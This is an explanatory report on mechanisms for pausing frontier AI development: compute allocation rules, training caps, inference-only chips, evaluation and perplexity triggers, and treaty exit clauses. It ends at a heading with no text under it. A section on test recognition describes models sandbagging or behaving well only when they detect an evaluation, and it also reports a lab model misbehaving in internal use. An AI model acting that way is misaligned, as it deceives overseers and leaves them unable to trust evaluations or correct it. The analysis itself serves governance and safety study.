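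If everything had to be published, companies would keep their best code and methods out of the safety experiments for fear of leaking them, and researchers would learn less about the models that matter. So the proposal would exempt some code by prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors to withhold more in particular cases. Auditors would have to make sure that any progress in capabilities was still published. This brings back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, but only in disputed cases.

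Because the details are uncertain, the AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until they produced mostly safety research, then raise the minimum to about 25%. Alternatively, auditors could judge the research and estimate how much the company stood to gain from any capability insights. The group considers this option competitive with the one it prefers.

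A government would lift the allocation rules by changing the percentages. Companies would still have the same chips and could return them to training as soon as customers released them. Customers might be the main obstacle, since they would have come to rely on plentiful and probably cheaper inference. Training a new frontier model would then take months. Companies could not take back any methods they had published. The AI Futures Project wants an American rule to require publication of safety research only, and reserves full publication of AI research for an international agreement.

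The strictest inference minimum would be 100%, which amounts to a pause. Any chip that wasn't serving an outside customer would have to stand idle, so a breach would be fairly easy to recognise. The group sees this as a stopgap until a government has rules that allow some training. During the pause, companies might still stockpile data for later training, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

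A percentage limit also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's stock of chips grows tenfold, 5% of it equals half of the original stock. The government would have to keep measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that most of the extra time gained from a constant share comes at relatively low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when more capable AI could help with safety research and moving fast would be more dangerous.

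Companies would still have the chips they bought during the restriction when it ended. The AI Futures Project calls this stockpile "dry tinder", because the collapse of an agreement could set off very rapid progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how growth in computing power affects the time each side has to respond to a secret advance by the other. The stockpile matters most under international agreements, which could last for years. For those, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the two sides could not count on keeping their chips if the deal broke down. This would deliberately make it harder to return to the old race.

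Companies would keep earning money under the allocation rules, so the largest loss would probably be the lead that the United States would give up if it acted alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal by training on the outputs of American models and copying American methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely. It predicts that limits on computing power would use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up most of its computing power falls back by fewer steps than one might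 expect.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would impose no fixed shares until automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from the most dangerous research to inference, new applications or safety work. If research never passes the threshold, there is nothing to undo. In IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that preparations should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because a government might carry it out badly.

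Percentages are harder to abuse than rules that depend on expert judgement. They apply equally to every frontier company, so an official can't easily use them to punish one that the government dislikes. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a breach, but the breach would be easier to prove.

### A cap on training computation

Allocation rules limit how much of its computing power a company can use for research, while a training cap limits how much can go into any one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers AI chips handle. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes one scheme, which caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

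Under this scheme, the American government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. AI chipmakers would build in controls requiring large clusters to get regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. An international agency would later take over the cap. It could lower the cap as methods improved, or raise it if that was safe, for example when developers could offer something like provable guarantees.

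The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty is far stricter than Aguirre's proposal. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare and get approval for those above 10²². A cluster running at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about 116 days to reach his training cap, but less than three hours to reach the treaty's.

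Both caps can be compared with the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that the training probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If we guess that each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips running for five months would have done about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On that estimate, Aguirre's cap would limit models to roughly the training compute of the largest current ones, and the institute's cap would limit them to about a thousandth of that.

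A cap on computation needs rules for what counts toward it. Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected the finished model, including later training and data preparation. If a developer trained a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large one's training would count too. But if a company trained several models and people chose which to keep, the discarded ones wouldn't count. Companies could therefore run as many experiments as they could afford, provided each stayed below the cap.

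Those experiments are one reason a cap does not freeze capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computation today. To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and each cut would make enforcement harder because smaller runs need fewer chips.

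Capability can also rise after training. A model that spends more computation on a question, for instance by working through many possible answers, can often solve problems it would otherwise fail. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes a shift from scaling up pretraining to scaling up inference. He argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference mainly to serve customers or to train better models inside the lab. A full accounting like Aguirre's would include inference that feeds into training. Inference for customers needs its own limit, which is presumably why his scheme has a second cap.

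*The Closing Window* (2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. It describes the loss caused by new paradigms and inference scaling as almost impossible to reverse. If so, a training cap will be less useful the longer governments wait to adopt it.

A government can raise a cap just by setting a new number, and a company that still has its chips and a prepared design could then begin a larger run immediately, though the first results would take months. A country could also lift a cap that its rivals ignored. Aguirre proposes that the United States warn other governments from the start that its pause may end if they don't take similar steps.

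Lifting a cap all at once could be dangerous, especially if the cap had worked well. In the example above, suppose the regulator cut the cap by two-thirds each year and held capability steady for three years. The improved methods would still exist, so restoring the original cap at once would allow a jump in capability equivalent to using 27 times as much computation. Tripling the cap three times, several months apart, would allow the same total increase but give people a chance to test the new models at each level. A fixed cap would leave less room for a sudden jump, because developers would have used the better methods as they found them, but capability would have risen throughout.

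### The hardwired pause

All the measures so far leave the world's AI chips able to train new models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposed replacing those chips with inference-only ones. Three of the researchers, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in an article for Mint. The world would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and owners would phase out their existing ones as inference-only chips became plentiful. The pause might last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training became more efficient.

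The plan relies on differences between training and inference. At each step of training, chips work out how each weight contributed to the model's errors and adjust it. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so training a very large model requires tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. During inference, the chips read the weights without changing them and calculate an answer one piece at a time.

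Generating text in this way needs a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. Yuan and Long (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that an ordinary AI chip uses only a few per cent of its arithmetic capacity for this task. A designer can therefore leave out much of what training requires and still have a good inference chip. Holliday told Nautilus that the proposed chips would restrict operations that training needs, and that manufacturers could configure them to run only approved models.

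The extreme version builds the model into the chip. Its weights become part of the circuit, so no software can change them. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes such a chip to reduce the energy used for inference, and a company called Taalas already makes them. According to AI Central, a new model requires changes to only two of about 100 metal layers in the Taalas chip, and the company claims that it can begin shipping cards about two months after it receives the weights. These chips sell poorly while companies replace their models so often. A pause would remove that problem, because the approved models would stay in use for years.

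During the pause, people could keep using existing models, perhaps more cheaply than before, but nobody could practically train a new frontier model. The authors suggest an exception for research. With enough cooperation, countries could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would produce knowledge and keep some people in practice at training models, which should make it easier to resume development. Their size matters because they would also hold the equipment a country would need to break out of the pause.

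Control over chip manufacturing is realistic because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and ASML depends on mirrors from a single German firm. *The Closing Window* judges that tracking the production of new AI chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. The pause would therefore be weakest in its first years, when most of the old chips still existed. Governments would have to register nearly all of them and confirm, by inspection and other means, that nobody was using them for training.

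In the first year or two, while owners still had the old chips, governments could lift the pause about as quickly as an allocation rule. Once owners had scrapped the chips, factories would have to return to the old designs, or new ones, and produce at least 100,000 for a model on Astra's scale. Somebody would then have to install and connect them, and training would take months more. A restart late in the pause would probably take well over a year. A country that secretly wanted to resume would face much the same delay, which would make the pause durable. Storing the old chips under seal would shorten the delay in both cases.

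The AI Futures Project suggests a less drastic measure for an international agreement, retrofitting existing chips so that they can only do inference. Removing the modification might be much quicker than building a new chip, so a retrofit would probably shorten both the restart time and the breakout time. The group warns that if nobody has prepared such methods in advance, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to prove that it had stopped.

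A hardwired pause would be expensive for investors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months. It points out that nobody can undo the investment already made, and that the rest depends on the same bet on speed. Phasing the chips out would limit the loss, since owners would have replaced many of them within ten years anyway, and much of the equipment could earn money from inference in the meantime. Investors who had paid for growth in capabilities would still lose much of the return they had hoped for.

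Eichengreen and his co-authors add that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Such a monopoly could also make the pause hard to end. A company whose model ran on most of the world's chips and faced no competition from newer models would have good reason to lobby for an extension, and so would the makers of those chips.

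The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The authors acknowledge that leaders may lack the patience to cooperate for so long. The slow restart helps with this problem only once many of the old chips are gone.

### How the four measures compare

A government could combine these measures. The AI Futures Project would have a government start with the simplest measures and move to better but more difficult ones as its capacity grew. A country could likewise start with an allocation rule while it prepared a cap. The times and ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the reasoning above, since nobody has tried to lift most of these measures.

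| Measure | Speed of reversal | Main cost | Resistance to quiet abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Immediate; it ends by itself for each model | Days or weeks of lost progress per model; more if new models speed up research greatly | Very low when a company polices itself; moderate if evaluators can inspect a log |
| Allocation rules (70% inference, 25% published safety research) | Days or weeks to reassign chips, then months to train a model; published methods stay public | Much slower capability research and part of any national lead; revenue continues | Moderate; auditors can check the shares, but a fixed share loosens as companies add chips |
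| Training cap | A new number takes effect at once, then months to train a model; safer in steps | No models above the cap, and more intrusive checks if the cap has to fall | Moderate; raising the cap is a public act, but better methods and more inference weaken a fixed cap without any decision |
| Hardwired pause | Months at first; probably well over a year once the old chips have gone | Years without new frontier models, losses for investors and a risk of monopoly | Low to moderate at first; high once the old chips have gone |

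## Thresholds that would start a pause

A government or company with any of these four measures ready still has to know when to use it. A trigger is useful only if somebody can measure it before the danger arrives. A serious accident is easy to recognise, but a pause that begins after one can prevent only later accidents. The measurement must also mean much the same thing at every company, since otherwise the developer that tests itself most honestly would stop first. It must be hard to game as well, because a company facing months of lost work has a strong incentive to score just below the threshold.

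Training computation meets the first two requirements fairly well. A developer can calculate how much a run will use before starting it, and can count the operations in the same way as its rivals. But a fixed number becomes less meaningful as methods improve, as with a training cap. The main alternatives are to test models for dangerous abilities or to measure how well they predict text.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

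Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, built a scheme around dangerous capabilities evaluations. These test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to develop a biological weapon. The open letter of the same year wanted a pause straight away, whereas this scheme stops nothing until a model fails. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
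2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft and investigates why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and adds controls on its use.
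5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the tests for resuming might be harder and more varied than the tests that started the pause. Otherwise, a developer could make a small change that brought the model just below the threshold, resume training and soon cross it again.

Involving rivals is the most ambitious part of the scheme. If one company's model can help make a weapon, similar models elsewhere probably can too, or soon will, so stopping only the first would achieve little. But each rival would have to accept that its own model is similar, and give up revenue because of a test it didn't run on a model it has never seen. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computation as possible criteria for similarity, but leave the definition to later research.

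They also leave the danger threshold open. A pause is so disruptive that they want it to be rare, which favors a high threshold, but a high threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model will pass. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but those who agreed may still disagree about almost every actual case.

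Companies could game the scheme either to avoid a pause or to cause one. A developer might train its model to pass the tests without making it any safer. A developer in the lead might fake a failure to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would discourage faked failures by making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, but they would also keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train for them. Secret questions make the tests less transparent, but an auditor who kept the questions private and published the results would partly satisfy both aims.

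The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power:

| Version | Who informs other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
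| Mutual auditor | An auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on an auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, though it would be the easiest to start. A contract is stronger, but a company with a very profitable model could pay the penalty and carry on. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept, but it gives one private body the power to halt much of an industry. They want governments eventually to require testing and pausing by law.

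### The antitrust problem

Rivals that agree to stop developing products may be breaking competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from making agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts may reject public benefit as a defense for an anticompetitive agreement.

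Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each company could promise to pause without discussing it with its rivals. A company that discovers a dangerous capability could report it without mentioning its own plans or urging others to stop. Participants should avoid limits on price or output that would profit them, and should not retaliate against companies that stay out. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust lawyers and do not say whether a pausing agreement would be legal, but they note that other industries have obtained exemptions on matters of public importance.

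Some of these precautions would weaken the pause. Anthropic's offer to slow down depends on its rivals verifiably doing the same, and companies that can't discuss their plans will find it hard to assure each other of that. A shared auditor helps, since it can report a failure without competitors contacting each other. A legal requirement should remove most of the problem, because a company that obeys a regulator is not making a deal with its rivals.

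### What developers did after 2023

Developers have since adopted parts of the scheme separately, without the duty to stop when a rival's model fails. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from leaving out practices that other companies had already adopted.

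The commitments to pause were especially vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not say who would make the final decision. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe", with no measurable condition. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a promise only to consider a pause is very hard to violate.

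Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Under that standard, one company's dangerous model could become a reason for the others to continue, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme it would be a reason for them to stop.

Experts in the 2023 survey ranked scrutiny between labs among the least popular ideas, though more of them agreed with it than disagreed. Testing across companies has since made some progress. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both companies tested models that were already on the market, so the results came too late to stop a release.

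A year later, OpenAI did something like this internally. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored some access. Its existing tests had missed these failures, so a trigger based on those tests alone would not have started the pause. The pause began only because staff noticed the failures while using the model.

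### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold based on progress in pretraining, measured by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later training mostly draws them out. With this threshold, no one would have to guess which dangerous abilities to test for. Pachocki had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

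A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

Suppose a model predicts four tokens, giving them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.24, so on average it is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.24 equally likely options. If a better model gives the second token a probability of 0.4 and the other three the same probabilities as before, the log-perplexity falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 1.99. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

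OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The first and last columns below are Pachocki's published figures, and the other two follow from them if he uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
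|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

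Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Once developers had met the milestone, they could go on to a second limit. This would work as a conditional pause that starts at the limit and ends when developers meet the milestone.

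He thinks the matter is urgent because AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. When OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems began to arrive one after another. He can imagine a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. A log-perplexity of 0.70 may be close, since the drop from 0.76 is smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

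OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. It also supports shared standards for a commercial reason. It says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other labs were working to comparable standards.

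Developers can measure a model's perplexity throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. This is a large advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, because developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS observes. Perplexity also reflects gains from better methods, which a cap on computation misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, prefers perplexity to computation for this reason, though he is unsure that it is exactly the right metric for pacing.

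The score can't be used to predict which abilities will appear, or when. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that the abilities he lists would emerge at those levels. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins, based on a handful of models from one company.

### What perplexity misses

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that a model can improve greatly while its perplexity stays the same. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning has this effect. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from reasoning and later stages of training. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have stopped almost none of that progress. Scores have fallen quickly since then, so a limit would matter more today,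 but a company that reached it could still move its chips to later stages of training and keep improving its models. Pachocki's proposal therefore needs the "other measurements" it mentions, but he doesn't specify them.

Comparing companies is also difficult because developers use different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but a text contains fewer of them. Suppose one lab's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes (units of stored text), and another's has 0.90 with tokens that average five. Dividing each score by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the average token length gives 0.29 bits per byte for the first model and 0.26 for the second, so the second predicts text better despite its higher log-perplexity.

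Microsoft soon showed that labs can overcome this difficulty when they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in full that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, roughly level with the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and uses the same tokenizer, so the two scores are directly comparable. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other labs might need to measure bits per byte on different test data. OpenAI's code would also be an odd basis for an industry standard, because its own models may be unusually good at predicting code in its house style and would then reach the limit sooner than equally capable models elsewhere.

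A limit would also change how companies might cheat. Normally, a developer that trains on the test data makes its model look better than it is. Under a limit, a higher score would bring the model closer to a forced stop, so a company would have more reason to make its model look worse. It might train on less of whatever the test contains, or report the score of an earlier version. An inspector would have to check that the reported score came from the model in use.

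Even an honestly reported perplexity score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the measure doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy but is always 99.9% confident, while another is 80% accurate and always 80% confident. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and the second 0.50. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model would appear to be further from the limit.

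The same improvement in log-perplexity also matters more as models get better. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above 0, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error. A fall a quarter of that size, from 0.70 to 0.68, would also remove a fifth of what was left. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

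The proposal is still incomplete as a trigger for a pause. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki names neither the first limit nor a starting date. According to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), Reuters pointed out that he also doesn't say exactly what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Nor does his essay discuss antitrust law, although a promise among competitors not to build models that exceed a certain standard is the kind of agreement that worried Alaga and Schuett. Sam Altman has linked the idea to the companies' promise in the White House accord to establish safety standards, but a voluntary accord probably wouldn't protect them if a court found a shared limit anticompetitive.

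### When models recognise a test

Since perplexity misses so much, a pause would still need behavioural tests, which are becoming less reliable. These tests put a model in a situation and record its response. The results are useful only if the model would respond similarly outside the test. Test situations often contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave or a computer system with no real users. As models become more capable, they get better at noticing these clues.

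A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may have learned to behave well in tests without any plan to deceive, because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as perplexity falls, and expects the main current methods of checking alignment to degrade further.

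Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models detect the test half the time and behave safely whenever they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and that chance rises to about 6%. If they detect it 90% of the time, the chance is about 9%, barely below the 10% chance for an untested model.

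A failed test is still good evidence of danger in all three cases. But a trigger based on these tests would fire less often as models improved, and regulators could easily mistake this for progress in safety. Keeping the questions secret helps against a developer that trains for the test, but it doesn't prevent the model from recognising that it is being tested. More realistic tests help for a while. Developers can also look for misbehaviour in records of ordinary use, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in 2026, but by then the model is already in use.

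Perplexity is much less exposed to this problem, because developers calculate it from the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, which pretraining trains the model to predict as well as it can. A perplexity limit would also stop development by default, whereas a behavioural trigger stops it only when a test finds something wrong. But developers would still have to show that they could monitor a model well enough to go past the limit. If they relied on behavioural tests to show this, the same problem could end the pause too early.

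## Conditions for lifting a pause and who decides

Somebody has to judge when it is safe to end a pause, even if a measurement started it. Governments have little practice at writing that judgement into a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None names an achievement that would end the treaty. Their exit clauses deal mainly with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

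Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used to train any one model. The cap rises when the parties satisfy a relaxation condition, and the agreement ends permanently when they satisfy a termination condition. He counts termination as an extreme form of relaxation because a high enough cap restricts nobody. He expects the cap to rise gradually.

He also assumes that the signatories can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that comes to find the exit rule intolerable could then break the agreement with little material loss. He therefore wants an exit rule that governments will tolerate and that also tracks the danger.

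### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: states can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its letter or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
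- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave. Accuracy also tends to conflict with verifiability, since a date is easy for anyone to check but doesn't measure the danger.

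| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
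| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. In his text, Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low, not medium.

An agreement with no exit condition could still end, because international treaty law lets the parties dissolve it at any time if they all consent. In rare cases a state can also leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement were about to overtake its members. Otherwise, one state's refusal to consent could keep the pause going after the danger had passed.

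A fixed time limit is simple and familiar, and it could serve while negotiators work out a better condition for lifting the pause. But developers who expect the pause to expire can spend it preparing for a larger training run, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to apply pressure.

An end to AI-related incidents seems a poor test for lifting a pause. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause more. A few years without incidents from existing models would also be weak evidence about stronger ones. Finke makes both points himself, so his "medium" rating for the test's accuracy looks too high.

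A global AI project would remove much of the pressure to race by replacing competing developers with one joint effort, while everyone else stayed under the cap. Its builders could then go slowly, but its creation wouldn't show that advanced AI was safe, so the project would still need its own rules for when to proceed. If the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the pause in force by staying out.

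Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke uses the term for both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of more capable AI, including cyberattacks and job losses. It is difficult to decide how much progress is enough. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Or they could list specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, and ask the council to judge whether they have been solved. One candidate is finding a method to extract the algorithms that a model has learned and prove that they meet a safety requirement. Many developers regard such proofs as out of reach.

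A practical test is easier to pass, but a system that should fail is also more likely to pass it. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system designed to refuse harmful requests. None found a way to defeat it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a pause had depended on the private test, it would have been loosened on evidence that the public challenge then overturned.

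### Exit clauses in three treaties

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, limited the warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It was to last until at least 31 December 1936. With two years' notice, any of the five could end it for all of them on that date or later. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, as Time reported the following week, just early enough to end the treaty on the earliest possible date.

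The Washington Naval Treaty took effect on 17 August 1923 and lasted a little over 13 years, although Finke writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. The shorter duration weakens the case for a fixed term. The treaty bound five rivals for its minimum term, though Finke notes that several violated it in spirit or outright, and it ended on the first day its text allowed. Japan's two years' notice gave the others time to negotiate a replacement, and the treaty required all five to meet within a year of the notice, but no new agreement kept Japan in.

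The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles, and it had no end date. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing country had to say what the events were, but nobody else had to agree. A joint commission discussed compliance and possible amendments, and the two countries reviewed the treaty every five years, but neither process could stop a withdrawal.

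According to the Federation of American Scientists, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and it left exactly six months later. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) quotes him objecting earlier that year to any treaty that "prohibits us from pursuing promising technology to defend ourselves". The treaty's purpose was to hold back that technology. A government could make the same complaint about an AI pause, and it would sound more convincing as the next model looked more promising.

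In practice, then, the "extraordinary events" clause gave each side little more than six months' warning. Yet the ABM Treaty lasted nearly 30 years, more than twice as long as the Washington treaty, so an easy exit doesn't necessarily mean a short life. Such clauses can also leave states arguing over whether a withdrawal counts. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't recognise its departure. (Finke gives that treaty's notice period as six months, but its Article X requires three.)

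The members of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer were not yet sure which restrictions they needed, so they committed themselves mainly to research. Two years later, they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. According to Finke, a country can leave either agreement only after four years and with a year's notice, and none has done so.

Finke uses the same two steps in reverse order. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, he would impose the restrictions immediately and work out the conditions for lifting them later. If governments then failed to agree on those conditions, they would be left with restrictions and no way to lift them, whereas failure to agree on the Montreal Protocol would have left them with no binding limits. A plan that postpones the exit conditions therefore needs a deadline or some other way to end the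 restrictions.

### Five years, and four months' notice

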